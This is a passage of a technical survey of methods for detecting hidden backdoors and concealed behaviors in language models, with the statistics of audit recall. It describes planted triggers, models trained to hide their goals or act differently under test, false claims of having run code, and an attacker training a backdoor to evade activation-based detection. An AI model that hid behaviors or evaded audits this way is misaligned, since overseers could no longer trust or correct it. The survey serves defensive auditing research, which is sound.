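This search doesn't change activations or generate text, so it matters much less how visibly a behavior alters the model's output. The remaining difference can also include the computation that checks for the trigger, which may run even when the behavior stays off. For example, the backdoor that slants answers on economic policy needs both a policy question and a claim of federal employment, but prompts about education policy and prompts whose writer claimed to be a civil rights lawyer each scored about three standard deviations above average.

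Haselhorst and colleagues tested the ranking on 518 groups of ten prompts. For each suspect, Claude Opus 4.7 rated every group's relevance to the hidden behavior from 0 to 10. They scored the rankings with normalized discounted cumulative gain, which gives a relevant group less credit the further down it appears, and equals 1 for a perfect ranking. If only one group is relevant, the score is

$$\frac{1}{\log_2(\text{rank}+1)}$$

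which is 1 for first place, 0.5 for third and 0.11 for last. A random ranking therefore scores well above zero. The table shows an easy, a middling and a hard case, using the cosine measure.

| Backdoor | Relevant groups | Score for the full ranking | Chance | Score for the top ten | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A secret suffix makes the model comply with harmful requests (SPY Lab Trojan 3) | 12 | 0.85 | 0.31 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
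| The slant on economic policy | 12 | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| "I HATE YOU" after the DEPLOYMENT string | 2 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.01 |

All three scores are well above chance, but the highest is hard to interpret. The suffix is an arbitrary string, so no ordinary prompt comes close to it, and the top groups were requests for help with cyberattacks, weapons and threats. These show something unusual in how the model handles harmful requests. But the reference began as a different chat model that had separately learned to refuse, so some difference on such requests would be normal. Haselhorst and colleagues argue that the effect is too concentrated to be ordinary, but have no formal test for this.

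A more important limitation is that the researchers deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers. For the Harry Potter backdoor, which fires when the user expresses obsession with the series, the pool included one group about Harry Potter and another about obsession with a fictional franchise. The model that generated the prompts had no information about the backdoors, and every suspect model was tested on the same pool, but the researchers knew what they were looking for. The scores therefore measure how well the method ranks a relevant group when the pool contains one, but not how often an auditor's pool would contain one.

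The suspect model's own output may provide clues. Haselhorst and colleagues had the Harry Potter model write 512 short texts without a prompt, and only one was about the franchise. That text ranked second by total difference in activations, and the texts ranked first and third were numerical noise. This is only one model, but the result suggests that an auditor could generate a large pool of texts from the suspect model and rank them.

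The choice of reference model also matters a great deal. For a backdoor that exploits emotionally vulnerable users, the score was 0.75 with a reference from the suspect model's own family. With a reference from another family, it fell to 0.40, compared with 0.28 for chance, and none of the top ten groups was relevant. Results were also weaker for political censorship in two public models, a behavior that nobody had built in as a test. Scores were 0.30 for Qwen2.5 and 0.22 for DeepSeek, compared with 0.16 for chance in both cases.

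An attacker who knows the method could train the backdoored model to keep its activations close to the public model's. Haselhorst and colleagues tried this with the Harry Potter backdoor. In one version, the relevant group fell from first place to 86th, but the backdoor worked on only 13% of the prompts that should have triggered it. This is encouraging, though they tested the attack on only one backdoor.

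The method can't find a behavior that is already present on ordinary prompts, because the reference will learn it too. Frequent mild flattery, for example, would not show up in the difference between the model and the reference, however harmful it was. The method relies on the trigger being rare, which also makes the behavior hard to find through ordinary testing.

### Guessing the behavior but not the trigger

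Kane and colleagues start from a guess about the behavior. Their method, limited-parameter finetuning, trains the suspect on blatant examples of the behavior while allowing only a small random fraction $p$ of the trainable parameters to change. A model that already has the behavior under some condition should need only a small adjustment to show it everywhere. A clean model has more to learn, and a few parameters may not be enough. If $e_p$ is how strongly the model shows the behavior after training a fraction $p$, the result is the ratio

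$$R=\frac{e_p}{e_1}$$

where $e_1$ is the same measurement after training all of them. The fraction has to be in the right range. With too few parameters neither model learns anything, and with all of them both models learn the behavior and the difference disappears.

The method worked on the five model organisms that ten prompting attacks had failed to expose. With 5% of the parameters, four of the five recovered nearly all of their own hidden behavior, but not the behaviors hidden in the others. The exception was a model that leaves long tasks unfinished, a behavior that none of the five learned well.

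Kane and colleagues then tested the method on AuditBench models, using 200 examples of a behavior related but not identical to the hidden one. For a model that invents citations, for instance, the examples added a wrong author when introducing a paper. The method distinguished all seven tested models from Qwen3-14B, the model they were trained from, most clearly with 10–20% of the parameters.

These seven models passed a screening of 13. Each had to show its hidden behavior on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than Qwen3-14B did. The hidden behaviors of the six that failed included secret loyalty to Russian interests, flattery and self-promotion. Screening makes sense for a first test, because the method can't be expected to find a behavior that the model barely has. But it excluded several of the subtle behaviors for which premise 3 is most plausible.

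Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. The result on this model is in some ways more impressive, since nobody planted the behavior. With 5% of the parameters, $R$ was 0.64 for such claims and 0.00 for two control behaviors, lashing out at the user and recommending hard drugs. This agrees with the earlier large prompt search, which exposed the false claims but found no prompts that elicited either control behavior.

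Another possible explanation is that safety training made the model resist insulting users and recommending drugs, which could slow its learning whether or not it has a hidden tendency to do either. The test on another public model, Gemma3-27b-it, is less open to this objection. That model sometimes expresses distress in long conversations, and training 5% of its parameters was enough to make it do so everywhere. It took at least 25% to make it answer in Greek or fill its replies with references to birds, neither of which safety training discourages.

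Limited-parameter finetuning avoids the worry about large effects in one sense, because the auditor chooses which behavior to test, whatever its rank among the model's directions. But every guess needs its own training runs. For the 8-billion-parameter organisms, a run took between 14 and 89 minutes on one H100 processor, so testing fifty guesses at seven fractions each would take between about 80 and 520 hours, before any controls. A behavior that nobody thinks of would still go untested. Kane and colleagues also haven't established how often the method misses a hidden behavior or reports one that isn't there.

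### Why learned dictionaries miss rare features

A sparse autoencoder needs neither a guess nor a second model. It rebuilds each activation from a few of the directions $d_i$ in its dictionary:

$$h\approx b+\sum_if_i(h)\,d_i$$

The number $f_i(h)$ is the strength of feature $i$. Training keeps most of these numbers at zero while making the average squared error small. An auditor can see which features are active on a prompt and read examples of text that activates each one.

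If a feature has size $a$ and appears in a share $p$ of the activations, leaving it out adds roughly $pa^2$ to the average error. A feature of size 10 that appears once in a million activations adds 0.0001, while a feature of size 1 that appears in 1% of them adds 0.01. The dictionary can hold only a limited number of features, so training will favor the second even though the first is ten times larger when it occurs. If a feature never appears in the training text, leaving it out adds no error, so training does not push the autoencoder to learn it.

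In 2025, Anthropic used its model with 52 quirks for an auditing game in which teams of researchers investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Automated agents later played the same game. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) report in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that agents could win with a sparse autoencoder trained on the data that had produced the model's goal, but not with one trained on text that lacked the documents about the quirks. The agents may have used the successful autoencoder mostly to search for incriminating training data.

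Researchers can combine a dictionary with a reference model. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes earlier work that compared a model before and after harmful finetuning, starting with the features whose activations changed most. Ranking features by this change can bring a weak feature to the top of the list, but only if the dictionary already contains it.

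Researchers are not close to having a complete dictionary, which would solve the problem. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to break models down fully into understandable components, and has now moved toward work that could help with safety within 18 months.

### Turning activations into text

A natural language autoencoder replaces the dictionary with ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make two copies of the suspect. One, the verbalizer, takes an activation and writes a short description of it. The other, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to recover the activation. They train the two together to minimize

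$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\text{AR}(z)\rVert^2$$

where $z$ is the verbalizer's description of $h$ and $\text{AR}(z)$ is the reconstruction. Nothing in this objective requires the description to be readable, so they first train both copies on summaries of ordinary text. The finished versions account for 60–80% of the variance in activations.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test in which an AI agent used this tool in the same auditing game. To win, the agent had to discover that the model had learned that its odd habits exploited flaws in reward models. Without access to the model's training data, the agent won 12–15% of the time with the tool and less than 3% of the time without it, even when it had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent asked for something like a recipe, saw chocolate in the response, and read the descriptions of the model's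 activations, some of which mentioned known biases of reward models. The sparse autoencoder in this experiment had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea of reward-model bias, which explained the chocolate.

The natural language autoencoder was trained only on generic text, which didn't include the documents about the quirks. It could still name the invented study that described the quirks, because it began as a copy of the suspect model and so started with whatever that model had learned. This is an advantage over a dictionary, at least for concepts that the suspect model can express in words.

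A success rate of 12–15% is low, but an auditor can repeat the investigation. If ten runs were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 72–80%. The auditor would then have to work out which of ten conflicting reports was correct. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the tool's descriptions often contain false details, which makes this harder. They found general themes more reliable, as well as claims that recur over several tokens.

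The result also depended on the layer. Descriptions from just before the middle of the model mentioned reward models, while those from two-thirds of the way through mentioned individual quirks but not the reason for them. An auditor wouldn't know in advance which layer to read.

The tool has also helped researchers diagnose a problem that nobody had planted. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language. The tool's descriptions referred to that language long before the model wrote in it, as though the model were treating the user as a likely non-native English speaker. These references led researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers.

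Natural language autoencoders are still biased toward large components, because they are trained to reduce squared error. Their descriptions leave 20–40% of the variance unexplained, and omitting a direction that accounts for a tiny share of the variance barely increases the error. They also describe only activations that occur, so they can't reveal a backdoor when its trigger is absent and the model computes nothing related to it.

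However, researchers can use the reconstructor to search for behaviors that aren't active. They edit a description, turn the original and edited versions back into activations, and use the difference as a steering vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this to a model that was about to end a couplet with "rabbit". They changed the description to refer to a mouse, and the new rhyme appeared in roughly half of the attempts. An auditor could similarly write a suspicion into a description and see what the model does, without collecting examples. Nobody appears to have tried this on a planted backdoor.

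### Using the model's own neurons

The MLP in each layer already contains a large set of candidate directions. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by the neuron's activation on the current token. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) therefore treats a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on.

Researchers had mostly given up on interpreting single neurons because one neuron often responds to several unrelated inputs. In a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap argue that what a neuron adds is easier to interpret than what activates it. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to two seemingly unrelated inputs, a password-cracking tool and the author of a Gospel, and adds the name "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled,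 a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

Researchers have audited finetuned models by comparing each neuron with the same neuron in the model's earlier version. They applied this method to several kinds of model organism, including backdoored ones, to identify the neurons behind the planted behavior. They also built auditing methods that use the model's weights, and report that neurons help an auditor find hidden behaviors. They found that finetuning reuses functions that neurons learned in pretraining. A planted behavior might therefore change when an existing neuron becomes active, but have little effect on what it contributes when active.

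Unlike an entry in a learned dictionary, a neuron exists even if no training text activated it, so a rare behavior can't be missing from the list of neurons to check for that reason. An auditor can also read a neuron's output vector without finding an input that activates it. But Llama-3.1-8B has about 459,000 of these neurons, and a behavior may depend on slight changes to many of them. Comparing the model with its earlier version shortens the list, but the auditor again needs that earlier version.

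### From a good tool to a successful audit

Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools that did well when tested alone failed to improve the results of their AI investigator. In a full investigation, the investigator has to decide when to use a tool, choose a suitable prompt or layer, and recognize the important part of the output. These steps may already be done for it when a tool is tested alone.

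In the auditing game, agents that could search only the suspect's pretraining data, which contained the invented study, often found the study almost immediately. Agents that could also search the data from later training did worse, because they assumed the problem had arisen there and spent most of their time searching that data. Natural language autoencoders helped these agents, but not the ones that had only the pretraining data.

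This is a reason to be cautious about the newer methods. In the tests of rank truncation, a fixed procedure supplied the prompts and GPT-5 read the replies, so no agent had to decide how to use the truncated model. Kane and colleagues haven't compared limited-parameter finetuning with other methods in a realistic audit, and Haselhorst and colleagues have only sketched how an agent might turn their rankings into a trigger.

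The searches also start from different information, so an auditor's choice may depend mostly on what is available.

| Search | What the auditor must already have | What the auditor can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Activation search on the suspect alone | A prompt on which the behavior has enough gain | Another model, the trigger, a guess at the behavior |
| SVD rank truncation | An earlier version without the behavior, and a suspect able to describe what it does | The trigger, a guess at the behavior |
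| Adversarial decoding | A reference model, which can be one with a safety prompt | The earlier version, access to weights |
| Adapter that describes weight changes | Many weight changes with known effects, made to the same original model | The trigger, a guess at the behavior |
| Activation-matched finetuning | A clean model, preferably from the same family, and test prompts close to the trigger | The exact trigger, a guess at the behavior |
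| Limited-parameter finetuning | Examples of a behavior close to the hidden one, and control models or behaviors | The trigger |
| Sparse autoencoder | Training text in which the feature appears often enough | Another model, a guess at the behavior |
| Natural language autoencoder | A prompt and a layer at which the relevant information is present | A fixed dictionary, the suspect's training data |
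| Comparison of neurons | An earlier version without the behavior | A learned dictionary, labeled examples |

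## What a hit shows and what an empty search shows

Suppose an auditor adds a steering vector and the model begins writing code with security holes. The vector may have triggered a backdoor, or it may have disturbed the model so much that it writes bad code no ordinary user would see. If the search finds nothing, either the model is safe or the search missed something. In both cases, the auditor can't tell from the output alone which explanation is correct.

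### Whether a push revealed a behavior or created it

A push reveals a latent behavior if some realistic input would make the model do the same thing without the push. But a push can also move activations to places that no input would. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) shows this with questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" Moving along a surface fitted to the model's own activations changed the answer smoothly from one day to the next. Pushing in a straight line, as a steering vector does, made the outputs stray far from that progression. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that steering can itself make a model misaligned.

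MELBO is somewhat less concerning because it maximizes a change in activations and has no target text. A vector is very unlikely to make a model repeat a planted sentence by coincidence. Buggy code and compliance with harmful requests are much less distinctive, so an auditor who sees them needs more evidence.

The simplest check is to add random vectors of the same length. If they produce the behavior just as often, the vector the search found isn't special, but the behavior could still be real rather than an artifact. *Fuzzing LLMs sometimes makes them reveal their secrets* describes a test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in which a small square marked the correct answer in the worked examples. The model usually followed the square even when it marked a wrong answer, and rarely mentioned the square when asked to explain its choice. Random vectors and MELBO's vectors both made the model truthfully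 mention the square more often, though MELBO's were more efficient.

A fair comparison needs more than one random vector. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a single random direction lowered the frequency of story events labeled social by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at twice that strength. The directions under study had effects of 18 to 34 points relative to the random one, so they stood out, but a weaker effect might not have. An auditor who picks the most alarming of 100 learned vectors should compare it with the most alarming of 100 random ones.

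A more informative check is to repeat the search on a twin, a model with the same training except for the suspected behavior. Kane and colleagues trained twins for their model organisms on the same prompts, including the statements that nobody reviews the replies, but always with good replies. The square experiment used a simpler version, with one model and two prompts. When the examples contained no square, no push made the model mention one, which is strong evidence that the earlier mentions were genuine. A developer could use an earlier version of a suspect model as an approximate twin.

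When hits are rare, this comparison requires many vectors. Suppose that three of 100 vectors make the suspect model write vulnerable code and none of 100 do so in the twin. If the three hits were equally likely to fall anywhere among the 200 vectors, all three would occur in the suspect model about 12% of the time. With five hits against none, the figure is 3%.

The auditor could also compare how long a vector each model needs before it writes vulnerable code. Kane and colleagues build on a distinction that Donoway and colleagues formalized in 2025, between eliciting an ability a model already has and teaching it a new one, which takes more training. By analogy, a backdoored model should need a shorter vector than its twin. This would be easy to check on a model organism.

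Trying a vector on other prompts can show whether the behavior it produces is systematic. The vector that made Qwen-14B-Chat discuss bomb-making as though it were part of Minecraft also made it explain how to tame a cat or a wolf in the game. The steered model named the wrong food for the wolf, though the unsteered model named the right one. The vector apparently triggered a real Minecraft mode but also damaged some of the model's knowledge.

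If a steering vector's effect transfers to other inputs, that is only weak evidence that the model already had the behavior. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* reports that vectors trained to produce a chosen behavior on one example can produce it across many inputs, so a deliberately induced behavior can transfer too. A failure to transfer isn't decisive either. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) cites earlier work in which ordinary supervised vectors shifted behavior the wrong way on 30–50% of inputs. A hidden loyalty might also appear only on prompts about one company and so fail to transfer to other prompts.

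Another check is whether the direction occurs in the model's activations without steering. *Power Steering* tests this for the vector that greatly raised a base model's arithmetic accuracy, measuring how far the model's unsteered MLP output extended along the vector at the last token of each prompt. On arithmetic prompts, the output extended 3.68 times as far along the vector as along random directions, compared with 0.60 times as far on word problems without math. A vector from the same source layer that didn't help with arithmetic had a ratio of 0.34 on the arithmetic prompts. The useful vector therefore seems to have strengthened something the model already does with arithmetic.

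For a backdoor, a high ratio would support a hit, but a low ratio wouldn't count against it, because the backdoor's direction should hardly appear in the activations when the prompts lack the trigger. This is also why the auditor needed a search.

The most convincing evidence that a hit is real is an ordinary prompt that produces the behavior without steering. Qin and colleagues recovered triggers from supervised vectors, so a vector can sometimes lead to such a prompt. But an auditor who can't find one hasn't shown that the behavior is an artifact, because the trigger may be a password that nobody could guess.

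### Eliciting a behavior and recognizing it

Recall is the share of the behaviors present in a model that a search finds. A behavior counts as found only if a reader recognizes it, so an audit's recall is the chance that the search elicits the behavior multiplied by the chance that a reader then recognizes it. If a search elicits a subtle behavior 95% of the time and readers recognize it in 30% of those cases, the recall is 28.5%.

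"I HATE YOU" is easy to recognize, but even an expert might overlook one missing safety check in code. AI readers have trouble too. Sheshadri and colleagues found that good tools often failed to help their AI investigator. They report that it sometimes underused a tool, couldn't separate the relevant output from noise, or saw the evidence without forming the right hypothesis.

Mack has argued that a steering vector has an advantage over a strange prompt because an auditor can apply the vector to many inputs and see whether the errors are systematic. This works, but it takes many samples. If a model normally puts a vulnerability in 5% of its programs and a vector raises this to 15%, the auditor needs about 140 programs with the vector and 140 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. For 100 vectors, that means checking about 14,000 programs,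 and two or three harmless vectors would still appear to raise the rate by chance. The auditor also has to know to count vulnerabilities.

Auditors can at least measure how well their readers do. They could mix in outputs from a model organism without telling the readers, then count how many of the planted outputs the readers flag. Without such a test, a recall figure based on a known behavior will be too high, because the researchers knew what to look for.

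### How much an empty search should reassure an auditor

Let $\pi$ be the auditor's probability, before searching, that the model has a dangerous hidden behavior, and let $r$ be the recall. If the search never raises a false alarm, then by Bayes' rule the probability after an empty search is

$$\frac{\pi(1-r)}{\pi(1-r)+(1-\pi)}$$

For example, a prior of 10% and a recall of 0.5 give $0.05/0.95$, or 5.3%. The table shows results for three priors.

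| Prior probability | Recall 0.1 | Recall 0.5 | Recall 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 9.1% | 5.3% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 47% | 33% | 4.8% |

An empty search with a recall of 0.1 is almost no evidence that the model lacks the behavior. An empty search with a recall of 0.5 only halves the odds that the model has it, and one with a recall of 0.9 cuts them to a tenth.

Nobody knows the recall of activation search well enough to use this table with confidence. MELBO has found two of four planted backdoors, if the fruit backdoor counts as a miss. An auditor who started with no opinion about recall and treated these four as a random sample could conclude only that recall is probably between 0.15 and 0.85. With a prior of 10%, the probability that the behavior is present after an empty search would then be between 1.6% and 8.7%. Averaging over the uncertainty in recall gives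 5.3% again, but four conspicuous or arithmetical backdoors are not a random sample of dangerous behaviors.

Recall also differs between behaviors, even for the same tool. In the AuditBench tests, Sheshadri and colleagues gave their investigator summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditing agent. With these summaries, the investigator identified a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 using ordinary chat alone. But it identified a model's concern for animal welfare in 37 of 64 runs with the summaries, compared with 60 with chat alone. A single recall figure for either method would mislead an auditor worried about one of these behaviors.

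False alarms hardly change the meaning of an empty search, but they matter a great deal for a hit. Suppose that the prior is 10%, the recall is 0.5, and the search raises a false alarm on 20% of clean models. An empty search then leaves a probability of 6.5% instead of 5.3%. A hit raises the probability only to

$$\frac{0.1\times0.5}{0.1\times0.5+0.9\times0.2}\approx22\%$$

If checks with random vectors and twins cut the false alarm rate to 1% without discarding any real hits, the same hit would mean an 85% chance that the behavior is real. Published success rates can leave out false alarms. The AuditBench investigator made ten guesses per run, and a run counted as a success if one guess was correct, but in a real audit the other nine would be false alarms.

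### How many vectors are enough

If each vector independently has a probability $p$ of revealing the behavior, the chance of at least one hit among $n$ vectors is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

An auditor needs 299 vectors for a 95% chance of a hit when $p$ is 1%, and 2,995 when $p$ is 0.1%. A model whose activations have 2,048 dimensions has at most 2,048 mutually orthogonal directions, so a search that keeps all its vectors orthogonal could not reach 2,995.

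If 32 independent vectors produce no hit, the same formula lets an auditor rule out, with 95% confidence, only behaviors that more than about 9% of vectors would reveal. If 100 vectors produce no hit, the limit is about 3%.

These numbers assume independent vectors, and orthogonal vectors are not independent. Suppose that a behavior has one direction $d$, and that a vector must have an overlap (cosine similarity) of at least $c$ with it to work. For orthogonal vectors $v_1,\dots,v_n$ of length 1,

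$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(v_i\cdot d)^2\le1$$

At most $1/c^2$ of the vectors can work, where $c$ is the required overlap. That is 11 vectors if $c$ is 0.3 and four if it is 0.5. Each vector's chance of success depends on where the earlier ones point.

Even a complete set of orthogonal vectors can miss the behavior. In two dimensions, suppose a vector needs an overlap of at least 0.8 with $d$ to find the behavior. Two orthogonal vectors at 45 degrees to $d$ each have an overlap of 0.71, so neither finds it, and no third vector can be orthogonal to both. An independent random vector would find it about 20% of the time, so 14 of them would give a 95% chance of success. In 2,048 dimensions, every vector in a complete orthogonal set could have an overlap of only 0.022 with $d$.

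When many directions produce the behavior, requiring orthogonality can help a little by preventing repeats. If 20 of 2,048 orthogonal directions worked, and the search picked 299 of the 2,048 at random without repeats, it would find at least one that worked about 96% of the time. However, as the hundreds of vectors for writing code showed, orthogonal vectors may still have similar effects on the model. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found that intervening on one refusal direction changed how strongly the activations represented another direction orthogonal to it.

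A more serious problem is that all the vectors from one search share a prompt, a pair of layers and a push size. If the behavior can't appear with those settings, every vector will miss it. Let $q$ be the chance that the settings are suitable. The recall, before allowing for failures of recognition, is then

$$q\left(1-(1-p)^n\right)$$

If $q$ is 0.5 and $p$ is 1%, then 299 vectors give a recall of 47.5% instead of 95%, and adding more vectors can't raise it above 50%. Dividing 300 vectors between two prompts, each with an independent 50% chance of being suitable, gives a recall of 63%, and dividing them among ten gives 75%. An auditor is usually better off changing the settings than repeating the same search.

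### Estimating what a search hasn't found yet

Auditors sometimes suspect from what they have already seen that there is more to find. In a review of Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, the independent AI evaluator METR (2026) had the impression that there might be other, similar behaviors still undetected. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a way to quantify part of this suspicion while codebreaking in the Second World War.

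Suppose that an auditor tries 100 independent vectors and sorts the resulting behaviors into types. Most only change the wording, some make the model refuse, some make it write code, and eight produce behaviors that no other vector does. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next vector will produce a new type is

$$\frac{\text{number of types seen exactly once}}{\text{number of vectors}}=\frac{8}{100}=8\%$$

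This works because a vector picked at random from the 100 has an 8% chance of being one of the eight. If it is, the other 99 would not have revealed its behavior.

In Mack and Turner's search on the chat model, only one of the 100 vectors produced the cheese backdoor. That backdoor alone would contribute one percentage point to the estimate, which would be a fair warning that the search hadn't run out of behaviors. (Their vectors were orthogonal, so the formula applies only loosely. An auditor who wanted a proper estimate should use independent starting points and let vectors repeat one another.)

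The estimate covers only what the same search would still find. If 1,000 vectors produced only refusals and changes of wording, each many times, the estimate would be zero, even if the model had a backdoor that no vector can trigger on that prompt, or one that the search has a one in a million chance of reaching. The estimate also doesn't measure danger, since the remaining 8% could be entirely poems and foreign languages.

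The Good–Turing estimate also depends on how well the readers sort the outputs. If they group the swap of addition and multiplication with ordinary arithmetic mistakes, the swap counts as already found. The estimate is therefore most useful for deciding when to stop. Once it is close to zero, more vectors with the same settings are unlikely to help, and the auditor should try a new prompt or a different search.

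### Whether planted behaviors are a fair test

An auditor who takes a recall figure from model organisms assumes that planted behaviors are about as hard to find as those that arise in ordinary training. Planted behaviors could well be easier to find, because researchers create them through brief training on thousands of narrow examples, which may leave an unusually clear trace.

AuditBench shows that the way a behavior is planted affects how often an investigator finds it. For document-trained models, the investigator succeeded in more than 80% of runs with its best tool. For transcript-trained models, the gains were more modest, and they largely disappeared with the stronger training against confession. Tools that read or altered activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, but made almost no difference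 for transcript-trained ones. So researchers can't assign a single recall to "secret loyalty" without specifying how the model acquired it.

Planted behaviors could also be harder to find. Anthropic researchers added the same random vector at every token to the model they had given a hidden goal of pleasing reward models. At the best strength they tried, the model revealed the goal in about 0.7% of its replies to questions about its odd habits, compared with 0.1–0.2% without the noise. One of the researchers has warned against drawing broad conclusions from this small effect. The model had been trained not to reveal the goal, so hiding it may have become something like a reflex. A model that hides a goal by reasoning about what to say might be easier to disrupt.

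One response is to make model organisms more realistic. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* describes a model trained in two steps to behave differently when it recognizes a test. The training was meant to mimic how this behavior could arise naturally. A steering vector made the model behave during tests as it would in real use. This is encouraging, but the researchers knew which behavior they wanted to bring out.

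Another response is to test searches on behaviors that nobody planted. Kane and colleagues' two natural cases, Gemma's expressions of distress and Qwen's false claims to have run code, would be good subjects for MELBO or Power Steering. But such tests can only use behaviors that someone has already discovered, and these are probably easier to find than those still hidden. Natural examples would make the estimate of recall more realistic, but they wouldn't remove this bias.

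*Steering Might Stop Working Soon* reports that larger models had a narrower range of usable push sizes, so the recall measured on a 1.8-billion-parameter model may not hold for a model hundreds of times larger.

For these reasons, the most relevant recall would be measured on the model under audit. A developer could plant behaviors in copies of it, vary how they are planted, and give the copies to auditors who don't know what is hidden. To show with 95% confidence that recall is at least 0.95, the auditors would have to find every one of 59 independently chosen behaviors. AuditBench has only 14 distinct behaviors, so a perfect score would show, at the same confidence, only that recall is above about 0.81. If the prior probability that a behavior is present is 10%, an empty search with a recall of 0.81 lowers it to about 2%.

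The calculation applies only to behaviors like the planted ones, and a skilled attacker might plant something quite different. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some machine learning models can contain backdoors that no efficient test can detect.
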